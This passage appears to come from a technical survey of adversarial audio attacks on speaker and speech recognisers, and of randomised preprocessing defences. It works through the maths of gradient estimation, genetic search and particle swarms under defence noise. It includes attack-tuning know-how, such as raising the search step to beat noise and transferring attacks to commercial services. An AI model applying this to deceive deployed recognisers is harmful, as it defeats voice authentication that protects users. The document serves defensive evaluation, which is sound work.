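The table shows the share of recordings in which the system identified the correct speaker. Audio turbulence adds noise at 16 dB, and FeCo randomly clusters frames, here using the original features. AMR is a speech compression format that involves no randomness.

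| Recordings | Margin loss | No defence | Audio turbulence | FeCo | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 99.8% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| FAKEBOB | −0.10 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 85.5% | 94.2% |
| SirenAttack | −0.10 | 18.7% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Kenansville | −2.82 | 8.0% | 40.6% | 26.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | −45.87 | 0% | 77.8% | 16.3% | 6.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | −67.10 | 0% | 81.2% | 20.8% | 15.9% |

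Audio turbulence appears to defend very well against FAKEBOB and SirenAttack, but AMR compression, which isn't random, did almost as well on the same recordings and reduced accuracy on clean audio much less. This kind of test therefore can't show that a defence benefits from being random.

With audio turbulence switched on, the system recognised 95.4% of FAKEBOB's recordings but only 89.2% of clean ones. This is odd, because cancelling a perturbation should at best bring a recording back to the clean level. The 95.4% is good evidence that the noise removed most of the attack's effect, but the 89.2% is the better guide to the accuracy users would get.

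### Why the noise undid these attacks so easily

The margin loss is the true speaker's score minus the highest score of any other speaker. It is negative when the system names the wrong person, and a value near zero means the decision was close. Chen and colleagues explain that FAKEBOB and SirenAttack stop once they have a recording that works, so their recordings end up just past the decision boundary. PGD continues after it succeeds, and ten steps lowered the margin loss to about −46.

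With AMR compression, accuracy was 94.2% against FAKEBOB and 6.4% against ten-step PGD. The size of the perturbation doesn't explain this difference, because PGD's perturbations were slightly quieter, at 32.8 dB below the speech compared with 31.4 dB for FAKEBOB's.

A small margin makes an attack easy to undo, but it only partly explains why noise returned nearly all of these recordings to the right speaker. Noise that was equally likely to raise or lower the margin would have recovered only about half of them, so the noise must have shifted the scores towards the true speaker on average. It probably did so by disrupting the perturbation's precise pattern while leaving most of the voice intact. In terms of the smoothed loss, these recordings fooled the original model but not the average over its noisy versions.

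Audio turbulence also held up fairly well against PGD. At 16 dB, the defence noise had almost 50 times the power of ten-step PGD's perturbation, which may be enough to disturb even a strong perturbation. Kenansville had the opposite combination of a small margin and poor recovery. Its distortion was only 8.7 dB below the speech, so too little of the original voice may have remained for any preprocessing to recover.

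The study also tested Carlini and Wagner's L₂ attack, which has a confidence setting that controls how far past the decision boundary the adversarial audio must go. Raising this setting from 0 to 50 moved the margin loss from −1.12 to −51.43. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 42.0% with FeCo and from 89.1% to 78.5% with audio turbulence. The perturbation also became about 23 dB louder, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the margin alone. A defender should still test recordings with a range of margins, because an attacker who can query an undefended copy can keep increasing the margin after the first success.

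Noise flooding relies on much the same property. The flooding score roughly measures how far a recording lies from the boundary, so the defence should work best against attacks that stop early.

### Transfer attacks on speech recognisers

For a transfer attack, this kind of test matches the real threat, because there is no search for the noise to corrupt.

Attacks made without querying the target used to look weak against speech recognisers. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, cite earlier work in which adversarial audio hardly transferred, even between recognisers with the same architecture. Their method, ZQ-Attack, optimises the audio on several different recognisers together so that it doesn't depend on the quirks of one.

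The attacks reportedly succeeded for all ten target commands on speech recognition services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, with perturbations 21.9 dB below the original audio on average. A command counted as a success if at least one recording produced exactly the right text. In a smaller test, using a variety of substitute models raised average success from 81.25% with one model to 98.75% with two and 100% with four.

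Fang and colleagues also tested smoothing and down-sampling. In every setting, the attack still worked for at least nine of the ten commands on each service. Down-sampling to 10,000 Hz and then restoring the original rate stopped one command on two of the services and none on the others. All these transformations were fixed, so the results give reason for caution about filtering in general but are not direct evidence about random preprocessing.

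More recent studies differ on how easily adversarial audio transfers between recognisers. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found no transfer to Whisper-small from recognisers that, like DeepSpeech, choose a character for each frame. It suggests that the reasons include Whisper's different input features and its 30-second window, which lets it draw on clean speech around a three-second attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested the opposite direction and reports that adversarial audio made on Whisper-small transferred to larger and smaller Whisper models and to two frame-by-frame recognisers. Its attack changes speech features and then rebuilds the sound, so the two studies also differ in method.

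### Attacks on fine-tuned recognisers

Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) used the public models to make untargeted adversarial audio, then tested it on the fine-tuned ones. Across four recognisers and three languages, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% on clean speech to 92.6% on the adversarial audio, with perturbations at least 27 dB below the speech. Keeping a fine-tuned model private is therefore poor protection if the attacker knows which public model it came from.

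The table gives word error rates from the TransferBreaker paper, which tried two kinds of preprocessing in front of a fine-tuned Whisper-medium. One is CleanUNet, an ordinary speech denoiser, and the other is the diffusion purifier that Kühne and colleagues tested on DeepSpeech. The last row shows TransferBreaker itself, which uses no preprocessing and instead trains the recogniser on adversarial audio, including audio made on the public model.

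| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| CleanUNet | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

The purifier weakened the attack more than the denoiser did, but it more than doubled the error rate on clean speech, which Nafez and colleagues consider impractical when most users are honest. On DeepSpeech, the same purifier had almost completely prevented the attacker's exact sentence from appearing. The attack here was untargeted, so any wrong transcript counted as a success, and about half the words were still wrong after purification.

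TransferBreaker beat the purifier on both clean and attacked speech. CleanUNet did slightly better than TransferBreaker on clean speech but far worse under attack. TransferBreaker was also tested against a stronger attack, in which the attacker trained a substitute with the same defence, and the error rate for Polish rose from 24.2% to 44.1%. The preprocessing defences were not given an equivalent test.

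### Attacks on speech tokenizers

A speech tokenizer converts sound into the units that a language model processes, and many newer speech recognisers use one as their first stage. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) attacks this stage. Its method, T-SemAttack, changes the audio so that several public speech encoders represent its content differently. The attack relies on the changed audio disturbing other systems in the same way.

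The experiment tested several random transformations on VibeVoice-ASR, a recent speech recogniser, using English recordings from many speakers. The recogniser's word error rate on clean speech was 1.4%. The table compares T-SemAttack with Gaussian noise that was slightly louder than the attack's perturbation.

| Preprocessing | What is random | Error rate, Gaussian noise | Error rate, T-SemAttack |
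|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| Resampling | 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 Hz | 5.3% | 55.8% |
| Pitch shift | up to 4 semitones either way | 3.7% | 70.6% |
| Band-pass filter | centre from 100 to 6,000 Hz | 20.3% | 71.1% |
| Speed change | one of five speeds | 57.5% | 89.9% |
| AudioPure | noise added during purification | 8.7% | 21.6% |

Random resampling roughly halved the error rate, to an average of 55.8%, but the transcripts were still mostly useless. The defence uses only three sampling rates, so one could work well while another barely helps. A defender who uses so few options should report the error rate for each one.

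AudioPure did much better, although more than a fifth of the words were still wrong on average and the worst transcript had an error rate of 91.7%. The Gaussian noise column gives some idea of how much each transformation itself increases errors. AudioPure raised the error rate on noisy speech from 3.9% to 8.7%, while the speed change raised it to 57.5%. The speed change itself therefore probably caused much of that defence's 89.9% error rate under attack.

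The ranking of the defences changes with the attack, so testing a single attack isn't enough to choose between them. Against AudioShield, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, random resampling reduced the error rate from 51.3% to 16.0%, while AudioPure reduced it only to 37.5%.

T-SemAttack's perturbation is also fairly loud. It was 17.6 dB below the speech, and each sample could change by up to about 0.031, more than 15 times the limit in most of the SpeakerGuard tests. Listeners rated the sound quality 3.01 out of 5 on average. Zhang and colleagues aim for audio that people can still use normally and don't claim that the perturbation is inaudible. The result is therefore a serious concern for recordings that people expect to be a little noisy, but it doesn't show how the same defences would perform against a quieter transfer attack.

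### How to interpret a pass

A low success rate means little without some comparisons. The defender should also measure:

1. The same adversarial recordings with the preprocessing switched off. If they already fail there, the defence had nothing to break. An attack from an unsuitable substitute can make any defence look perfect.
2. Clean recordings with the preprocessing switched on, and recordings with random noise as loud as the perturbation. These show how many of the errors come from the defence or from ordinary noise.
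3. A fixed transformation that costs about the same clean accuracy. If it works equally well, the randomness isn't what broke the attack.
4. Each adversarial recording many times, with fresh random draws. A recording that succeeds on 10% of submissions looks harmless in a single trial, but an attacker who can play it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success.

With these comparisons, passing the test is direct evidence that the defence protects against similar transfer attacks, as long as the attacker doesn't prepare for the preprocessing. An attacker who knows about it can apply the same random transformation to the substitute models' input and build audio that survives it. None of the transfer tests of preprocessing described above included that step.

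A pass is much weaker evidence against query attacks, because a search that queries the defended system will favour recordings that survive the preprocessing.

A defence that fails this test could still work against query attacks, since noise too weak to break a finished perturbation may disrupt the search for one. To find out, the defender has to run the attack with the noise added to its queries.

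## How defence noise disturbs gradient estimation

An attacker who knows the gradient of the loss, its slope with respect to each sample, can improve the whole recording in a single step. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from the returned scores, and for a one-second recording at 16 kHz, the gradient has 16,000 dimensions, one per sample. The estimate depends on tiny differences between scores, so even faint defence noise can make it much less accurate.

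### Finite differences

The simplest method changes one sample at a time. The attacker raises sample i by the search step μ, queries the system, subtracts the original score and divides by μ:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + μeᵢ) − L(x)] ÷ μ

Here eᵢ is 1 at sample i and 0 everywhere else. If μ is 0.001 and the loss falls from 4.200 to 4.197, the estimated slope is −3. This is a one-sided difference. A paired difference queries on both sides of the current recording:

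gᵢ ≈ [L(x + μeᵢ) − L(x − μeᵢ)] ÷ 2μ

Pairing removes much of the error from curvature. For example, if the loss is x², the true slope at x = 1 is 2. With μ = 0.1, the one-sided estimate is (1.21 − 1) ÷ 0.1 = 2.1, while the paired estimate is (1.21 − 0.81) ÷ 0.2 = 2.0.

For a one-second recording, each update takes 16,001 queries with the one-sided method and 32,000 with the paired method. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier targeted attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers needed millions of queries.

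### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the samples at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, with an independent standard normal value for each sample, and measures how steeply the loss changes along it. Multiplying u by that slope gives a rough estimate of the gradient:

ĝ = [L(x + μu) − L(x)] ÷ μ × u

A single direction u gives little information about the gradient. If the true gradient for a two-sample recording is (3, −1) and u is (0.5, 1.2), the slope along u is 0.3. Multiplying u by this slope gives an estimate of (0.15, 0.36), which has the wrong sign on the second sample. Over many directions these errors cancel, and the average estimate approaches the true gradient.

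Ilyas and colleagues derive the method from a slightly different goal. Instead of lowering the loss at x itself, NES lowers the average loss over a cloud of random points around x:

L_μ(x) = E_u[L(x + μu)]

1. Write this average as an integral over all points in the cloud, with each point's loss weighted by its probability density.
2. Differentiate with respect to x. Only the density depends on x, because the loss at any given point stays the same when the cloud moves.
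3. Replace the gradient of the density with the density times the gradient of its logarithm. This turns the integral back into an average, which the attacker can estimate by sampling.
4. For a Gaussian cloud, the gradient of the log density is u ÷ μ, so the gradient of L_μ is the average of L(x + μu) × u ÷ μ.

Subtracting L(x) from every score leaves the average unchanged, because u averages to zero, but it makes the individual estimates much less variable. The usual version queries both u and −u, which gives the paired estimate

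ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x − μuᵢ)] ÷ 2μ × uᵢ

for n directions and 2n queries. Anyone comparing studies should check whether "samples" means directions or queries, because papers use the word for both. Most also write σ where μ appears here.

Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen target class. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries.

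*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) shows that matching the accuracy of finite differences takes at least about as many random directions as there are dimensions. Attacks save queries by using far fewer directions and accepting less accurate estimates. They work because even a very inaccurate estimate tends to point slightly downhill, and over many updates the useful part adds up while the errors partly cancel.

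### The cost of adding noise to each query

With defence noise of size ν, every query gets its own noise pattern v. To see what this does, assume that the loss is linear near the current recording, so that L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ. The dot means multiplying the two lists sample by sample and adding the results. The one-sided estimate for one direction becomes

ĝ = [g·u + α(g·v₁ − g·v₂)] × u

where α = ν ÷ μ is the noise ratio. The expected squared error follows in four steps:

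1. The signal g·u has a variance of ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient. The noise term α(g·v₁ − g·v₂) has a variance of 2α²‖g‖², because it contains two independent patterns.
2. Without noise, the estimate averages to g and its squared length averages (d + 2)‖g‖², where d is the number of dimensions. Subtracting ‖g‖² leaves a squared error of (d + 1)‖g‖², or about d‖g‖².
3. The noise term multiplies u, whose squared length averages d, so it adds 2α²d‖g‖².
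4. Averaging over n independent directions divides the total by n.

The squared error is therefore about

(d/n) · ‖g‖² · (1 + 2α²) for one-sided differences

(d/n) · ‖g‖² · (1 + α²/2) for paired differences

The paired version divides by 2μ instead of μ, which halves the noise and so quarters its variance. The last factor in each formula shows how many times more queries the attacker needs for an estimate of the same quality:

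| Noise ratio α | One-sided | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 201 | 51 |
| 20 | 801 | 201 |

Each column compares an attack with its own undefended version, but the two attacks need different numbers of queries even without the defence. A one-sided attacker can query the current recording once and reuse the answer for all n directions, which gives the same expected error with about n queries instead of 2n. For equal expected error, the paired method therefore needs twice as many queries as the one-sided method without noise, the same number at α = 1 and about half as many at α = 20.

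The number of dimensions doesn't affect the factor, because it multiplies the noise and the ordinary sampling error equally. It does affect the squared error without any defence, which is already 640 times ‖g‖² with 25 pairs and a one-second recording. Keeping the error at that level when α = 20 would take 5,025 pairs, or 10,050 queries, for every update.

This is a simplified model, and the factors are not forecasts of real query counts. An attacker may also accept worse estimates. When the estimates are this poor, the progress from an update of fixed length falls only with the square root of the factor, so at α = 20 a paired attack makes about one-fourteenth of its normal progress per update. It can make 14 times as many updates instead of using 201 times as many queries, but the errors also build up and make the perturbation louder. If the limit on the perturbation does not allow this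 increase, the full factor applies.

The model also applies to defences that don't add Gaussian noise, such as clustering or diffusion purification. For these, α is the standard deviation of the score when one recording is submitted repeatedly, divided by the standard deviation of the score changes that the attacker's steps cause without the defence. If these standard deviations are 0.006 and 0.003, α is 2, and the factors are 9 and 3.

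### What the noisy estimates show on average

The noise costs queries, but by itself it doesn't hide the direction. If the attacker repeats a noisy one-sided query for the same u many times, the average of the results is

[L̄(x + μu) − L̄(x)] ÷ μ × u

where L̄ is the smoothed loss, the attacker's loss averaged over the defender's random draws. This is an ordinary NES estimate with L̄ in place of L, so on average it points along the gradient of the smoothed loss, apart from the extra averaging over the attacker's own cloud. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a proof for the case without noise. The result doesn't need a linear loss or Gaussian defence noise, as long as the system makes a fresh random draw for every query.

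Byun and colleagues argue that finite differences fail against a noisy model because the function the attacker samples is jagged and has no gradient. That is true of any single set of noisy answers, but the average over the noise is smooth. The paper's first example of a smoothed loss that differs from the original is the sum of the squared inputs, whose average the noise raises by dν², or about 15 with d = 150,528 inputs and ν = 0.01. This increase is the same everywhere, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another, and the gradient doesn't change.

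In a real network, the smoothed gradient differs from the original. Byun and colleagues' second example is a single ReLU, a common network unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. Without noise, an attacker measures no slope on the flat side. With noise, the average output slopes gently there, at 16% of the full slope one noise standard deviation from the corner. The noise can therefore help the attacker find a direction that was undetectable without it.

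### Why the attacker cannot keep enlarging the search step

An attacker who knows about the noise can raise μ, which lowers α. Nobody needs to listen to the probing queries, so they don't have to sound like the original, and the limit on the finished perturbation doesn't apply to μ.

What limits μ is the shape of the loss. A large step compares two distant points, and the slope between them may say little about the slope at the current recording. Berahas and colleagues give a bound that combines the two problems. For one-sided differences taken one sample at a time, the length of the error is at most

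√d · (Kμ/2 + 2e/μ)

where K limits how quickly the gradient can change and e is the largest possible error in a returned score. Suppose K is 4 and e is 0.01. The part in brackets is 2.02 for μ = 0.01 and also for μ = 1, but only 0.4 for μ = 0.1, the best choice. If the defender makes e four times larger, the best step doubles to 0.2 and the bound doubles to 0.8. An attacker who adjusts μ therefore suffers much less from extra noise than one who leaves it alone.

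For paired differences, the curvature part of the bound grows with μ² instead of μ. Pairing therefore reduces this error for small steps, but the error rises faster as the steps get larger. Both bounds assume that the error in a score has a fixed maximum, which Gaussian noise doesn't guarantee.

The defence noise also makes larger search steps safer for the attacker, because it has already smoothed the loss. Gaussian noise of size ν and a Gaussian search of size μ together smooth the loss as much as Gaussian noise of size √(ν² + μ²) alone. If the attacker raises μ to equal ν, the smoothing increases only from ν to 1.41ν, so the gradient's direction may not change much. α is then 1, and the factor is only 3 or 1.5.

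The defender therefore needs a ν well above the largest step that still works for the attacker. To find that step, the defender can run the attack without the defence at increasing values of μ and note where it starts to fail.

### Random Noise Defense

Qin and colleagues' Random Noise Defense adds fresh Gaussian noise to every query and runs the classifier once on the result, instead of taking a vote over several noisy copies.

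Their Theorem 1 covers an attack that uses one noisy one-sided estimate per update. It assumes that the loss can't change faster than some constant rate, but not that it is linear. The theorem limits how large the gradient of the smoothed loss can remain, on average, after a given number of updates. The limit is proportional to

γ(α) = α + √2/2

and falls with the square root of the number of updates. The corresponding upper bound on the number of queries is proportional to γ(α)². Compared with no noise, it grows by a factor of 2γ(α)², which is the same as 1 + 2.83α + 2α². That is 5.8 at α = 1 and 858 at α = 20, compared with 3 and 801 in the linear model. The two agree on the 2α² term that dominates when the noise is strong.

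The theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of queries the attack needs, so a higher limit doesn't prove that an attacker will need more. It also guarantees only that the attack approaches a flat point of the smoothed loss, which may not be a successful adversarial input. Qin and colleagues prove a separate result for attacks that accept or reject each change, where noise can reverse the decision.

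Qin and colleagues tested the role of α on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with ν at 0, 0.01 and 0.02 and μ from 0.0001 to 0.05. The attacks were untargeted and could make at most 10,000 queries and change each value by at most 0.05. In general, more attacks failed as α rose.

At ν = μ = 0.01, NES had a failure rate of almost zero, as the linear model would predict. Undefended NES needed an average of 466 queries against another CIFAR-10 classifier in the study, and three times that is still far below 10,000.

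Steps that are too large also hurt the attacker. On ImageNet, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8% when μ grew from 0.01 to 0.05. ν isn't reported for this comparison, but a larger μ lowers α for any ν, so the noise can't explain the rise. The failure rate probably rose because a typical probe at μ = 0.05 changes each value by about the maximum allowed for the whole perturbation.

With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001 (α = 20), NES without averaging failed on 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 76.2% of ImageNet images. If the defence had multiplied the 466 queries by 201, the attack would have failed on nearly every CIFAR-10 image. Multiplying by 14, the figure for an attack that accepts poor estimates, gives about 6,500 queries, which fits the result better. A fixed query budget also makes a defence look stronger than it would against an attacker with more queries.

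Qin and colleagues then chose μ, and the amount of averaging, to suit the attacker. They also fine-tuned some classifiers on noisy images, so that the defence could use ν = 0.05. The table shows the results for NES:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack failed | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 1% | 74.9% | 0% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 73.0% | 24.5% |
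| Fine-tuning only | 91.7% | 40.7% | 74.7% | 3% |
| Fine-tuning and noise, ν = 0.05 | 92.4% | 51.6% | 71.2% | 42.1% |

Noise at 0.02 gave very little protection on CIFAR-10 when the attack was properly tuned. Testing only at μ = 0.001 would have made the defence look much better. Most of the improvement in the last row came from fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but nearly all of it came from the stronger noise on ImageNet. A defender who combines fine-tuning with noise should therefore also test the fine-tuned model without noise.

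### Defences that change something other than the input

Byun and colleagues separately studied the same method as Random Noise Defense, which adds Gaussian noise to the input, and called it Small Noise Defense. In their experiments, noise at a level of 0.02 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 73.9% on ImageNet.

Other defences change a later stage:

| Defence | What it changes | New random draw for each query? |
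|---|---|---|
| Random Noise Defense and Small Noise Defense | The input | Yes |
| Randomised feature defence | Hidden values inside the network | Yes |
| Output randomisation | The returned scores | Yes |
| Gradient confusion | The returned scores | No |

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add Gaussian noise to the values that pass between layers of an image classifier. Their analysis shows that the protection depends on the quantity

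2α² · ‖gradient with respect to the hidden values‖² ÷ ‖gradient with respect to the input‖²

The paper uses ν and μ for variances, so its ν ÷ μ is α² here. If the defender adds the noise to the input, the two gradients are the same and the quantity is 2α², the extra term in the one-sided formula above. Noise in a hidden layer can therefore disturb the estimate more than input noise of the same size if the loss is more sensitive to that layer.

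When Nguyen and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with Square, a random-search attack, the classifier's accuracy depended heavily on which layers received the noise. Accuracy was 28.9% with noise in the first block of layers, 71.7% in the eighth and 53.8% in the fifteenth. They also found that the gradient ratio rose after a step towards an adversarial image, which suggests that the noise disturbs the attack more as it progresses. Their analysis assumes that the model's average output under noise equals its original prediction. If so, an attacker can recover the original scores by averaging enough answers.

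*Output Randomization* (2021) randomises the scores after the model has calculated them. This leaves the input unchanged, but it can't disrupt a finished perturbation or affect an attacker who sees only transcripts, unless the change to the scores is large enough to alter the transcript.

Javeri and colleagues introduced gradient confusion, which changes the probabilities that an image classifier returns so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points away from the true one. It keeps the top label and limits the total change to the probabilities. Their theory describes a system that switches randomly between true and altered probabilities, but they conclude that it is best to return altered ones every time. The method does this, so it isn't random.

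Repeating a query and averaging the results doesn't help against this defence, because averaging removes random errors but not a fixed bias. Bandit is an attack that estimates gradients and reuses earlier estimates. With no defence and at most 1,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 98.0% of CIFAR-10 images. Input noise at 0.01 reduced this to 41.5%, and Javeri and colleagues' method to 28.1%.

The altered direction was still partly useful to the attacker. Over 100 rounds of Square on ten CIFAR-10 images, it differed from the original by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. A small step 28 degrees off course keeps 88% of its effect, so the angle alone hardly explains such a large drop in success. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish the cause. The defence also makes the returned confidences less accurate and adds about 15% to the running time. The study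 tested only images, and a version for speech would have to alter the probabilities for a whole transcript.

### FAKEBOB and other attacks on speaker recognisers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced FAKEBOB in *Who is Real Bob?*. It uses NES to attack speaker recognisers. They chose NES after it clearly outperformed particle swarm optimisation in a preliminary test. FAKEBOB makes 50 queries for each gradient estimate, in 25 pairs, with μ = 0.001. It then updates the recording using only the sign of each estimated value, and clips the result so that no sample differs from the original by more than 0.002.

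For a system that names one of its enrolled speakers, the loss is the highest score of any other speaker minus the target's score. Many speaker recognisers also reject a voice whose best score is below a secret threshold, so FAKEBOB has to estimate that threshold. It sets a provisional threshold slightly above the current score and raises it each time the score reaches it, until the system accepts the voice. On one system with a real threshold of 1.45, the estimate was 1.47.

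FAKEBOB achieved 99% targeted success on two open-source systems that can reject unknown speakers. It took an average of 86 updates on the i-vector system and 38 on the Gaussian mixture model system, or 4,300 and 1,900 queries at 50 queries per update. It also reached 100% on Talentedsoft, a commercial speaker recogniser, within an average of 2,500 queries.

Because μ is so small, modest noise should slow FAKEBOB considerably. With ν = 0.01, α is 10 and the paired factor is 51, which would raise the number of queries from 4,300 to about 219,000. But if the attacker could use μ = 0.01, the factor would drop to 1.5 and the total to about 6,450. Which estimate is closer depends on how the speaker recogniser's loss behaves over larger steps, and testing FAKEBOB only with its default settings can't show this.

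*Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) also uses paired NES, against systems that check whether a speaker is who they claim to be. It mentions that an attack can adjust the internal settings of a speech generator instead of individual audio samples. This search can have far fewer dimensions, and each step can change the waveform by much more than 0.001. The defender therefore shouldn't count on the 16,000 dimensions of a one-second clip to make the search difficult.

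### Gradient estimation on speech recognisers

There is less evidence for speech recognisers. Taori and colleagues combined gradient estimation with genetic search in their attack on DeepSpeech, so their 35% success rate doesn't show how well either method works alone.

The linear model is most plausible when the attacker can see raw outputs and calculate the probability of the target sentence, because that probability changes gradually with the audio. A single confidence value for the returned transcript is less reliable, because it can jump when a word in the transcript changes and the value then refers to a different sentence.

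Some attacks estimate gradients from final outputs alone. *PhantomSound* (2023) does this for audio with an existing method, Sign-Opt. It reports that making a perturbation usually takes about 5,000 queries, most of them for gradient estimation. To save queries, it reuses each estimate until the recording stops meeting the attack's goal. Noise could make this risky, because a bad estimate would also be reused.

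Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, use only the recogniser's transcripts to train a small neural network that predicts which perturbations will work. They then calculate gradients through that network instead of estimating the recogniser's gradient directly. Their attack achieved competitive results with significantly fewer queries than other black-box attacks.

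Defence noise would affect this attack only through the outputs used for training. Fitting a network to many noisy outputs partly averages out the noise, so the formulas for finite differences don't apply, and the noise may well hinder this attacker less than it hinders one who compares scores two at a time.

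## How noisy scores mislead population search

A population search keeps a group of candidate recordings and uses their scores to decide which ones to develop further, without needing the gradient of the loss. Because the search depends mostly on the order of the candidates, noise from the defence does little harm until it puts two of them in the wrong order. The harm then depends on how the attack uses the wrong order. One attack may pick a worse parent for a single round, while another stores a score that was good only by chance and relies on it for the rest of the search.

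### Genetic search and the choice of parents

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, introduced a genetic attack on a small network that recognises single words. Rajaratnam and Kalita later used it to test noise flooding. It works in rounds called generations:

1. Make a group of copies of the recording, each with faint random noise on some of its samples.
2. Query the system with every copy, and use the probability of the target word as the copy's score.
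3. Stop if the system labels the best-scoring copy as the target word.
4. Turn the scores into selection probabilities, so that copies with higher scores are more likely to become parents.
5. For each place in the next generation, draw two parents and mix their samples to make a child. This is called crossover.
6. Change a few of each child's samples at random, which is called mutation, and return to step 2 with the children.

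The attack produced the chosen word within 500 generations in 87% of 4,500 attempts. It changed only the lowest 8 bits of some of the 16-bit audio samples, so each changed by at most about 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The defence adds noise to the scores in step 2, which misleads the search in step 4. Suppose the noise gives each reading of the loss a standard deviation of 0.006, and one candidate's true loss is 0.003 lower than another's. Both readings contribute an error, so the measured difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.006, or about 0.0085. The worse candidate therefore looks better 36% of the time.

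If the attacker averages 16 readings of each candidate, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.0021 and the ranking is wrong only 8% of the time, but the comparison takes 32 queries instead of two. Reducing the error rate to 1% would take about 44 readings of each candidate.

A genetic search can make progress without ranking every pair correctly, because it only needs parents that are better than average. Suppose the true scores in a generation have a standard deviation of s, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and both follow a normal distribution. If the attack picks a fixed share of the top candidates, their average true advantage falls to

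s ÷ √(s² + σ²)

of what it would be without noise. With s = 0.003 and σ = 0.006, that is 45%. Averaging 16 readings of each candidate raises it to 89%, so the attacker pays 16 times as many queries to roughly double the progress per generation. Running more generations with single readings would usually be a better use of those queries, as long as the random changes that build up along the way don't make the perturbation too loud.

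As printed, Alzantot and colleagues' algorithm replaces the whole population in every generation. Each child gets its own score, so a lucky score affects only one round of parent selection.

Taori and colleagues adapted the method to whole sentences for their attack on DeepSpeech. Their version draws all parents from an elite group of top scorers, so noise does the most harm to candidates near the cutoff. Noise also affects the mutation rate, which depends on the difference between successive best scores.

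When the best candidate's transcript is within two character edits of the target, the attack switches to estimating gradients by changing 100 randomly chosen samples one at a time. This phase should be more sensitive to the defence's noise, because changing one sample in a five-second clip typically moves the loss about 280 times less than a random change of the same size to each of the 80,000 samples. Noise can also alter the transcript, which could make the attack switch phases too early or switch back.

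### Genetic search with transcripts only

In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018) attack the speech recognisers DeepSpeech and Kaldi without using confidence scores. They give each candidate one score for its acoustic distance from the original recording and another for the number of edits between the returned text and the original or target text.

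One candidate dominates another if it is no worse on either score. The attack starts with 100 candidates and runs for up to 50 generations. In each generation, it ranks parents and children together by dominance and keeps the best 30.

Defence noise affects only the text score, because the attacker can calculate the acoustic distance without a query. Faint noise often leaves the transcript, and therefore the score, unchanged. But when it changes a word, the score can jump by as much as it would for a real improvement.

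In this attack, parents compete with their children, so a lucky score can last across generations. If the noise happens to change a quiet candidate's transcript in the attacker's favour, and the attack keeps that score, the candidate will survive until another matches both its quietness and its transcript score. One of the two variants also copies its best candidates unchanged into the next generation.

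The untargeted attack raised the average error on undefended DeepSpeech from 0.5 to 5.4. The paper calls this a word error rate, but the figures appear to be counts of wrong words per clip.

### Particle swarms and the lucky best

A particle swarm moves its candidates around instead of replacing them. The attack that Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) introduced in *SirenAttack* uses 25 candidates, called particles, each of which is a possible perturbation. Every iteration has four steps:

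1. Query the system with the recording plus each perturbation, and calculate the loss.
2. Compare each particle's loss with its personal best, the lowest loss it has had so far. If the new loss is lower, store it along with the position.
3. Update the global best, the lowest loss that any particle has had, in the same way.
4. Move each particle by its velocity, which is

new velocity = w · old velocity + c₁r₁ · (personal best − position) + c₂r₂ · (global best − position)

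Here "best" means the stored position, r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, and w, c₁ and c₂ are settings. A run lasts up to 30 iterations, and its best particle helps to start the next run. With at most 300 runs, the attack could make up to 225,000 queries.

Du and colleagues ran their black-box tests on classifiers, and the attack succeeded 95.25% of the time on a network that recognises single words. They also attacked DeepSpeech, but with access to its gradients.

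Noise misleads the search most through the stored bests. Suppose all 25 particles have a true loss of 4.200, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.006 as before. The lowest of the 25 readings will on average be about two standard deviations too low, so the attack stores a best loss of about 4.188 instead of 4.200.

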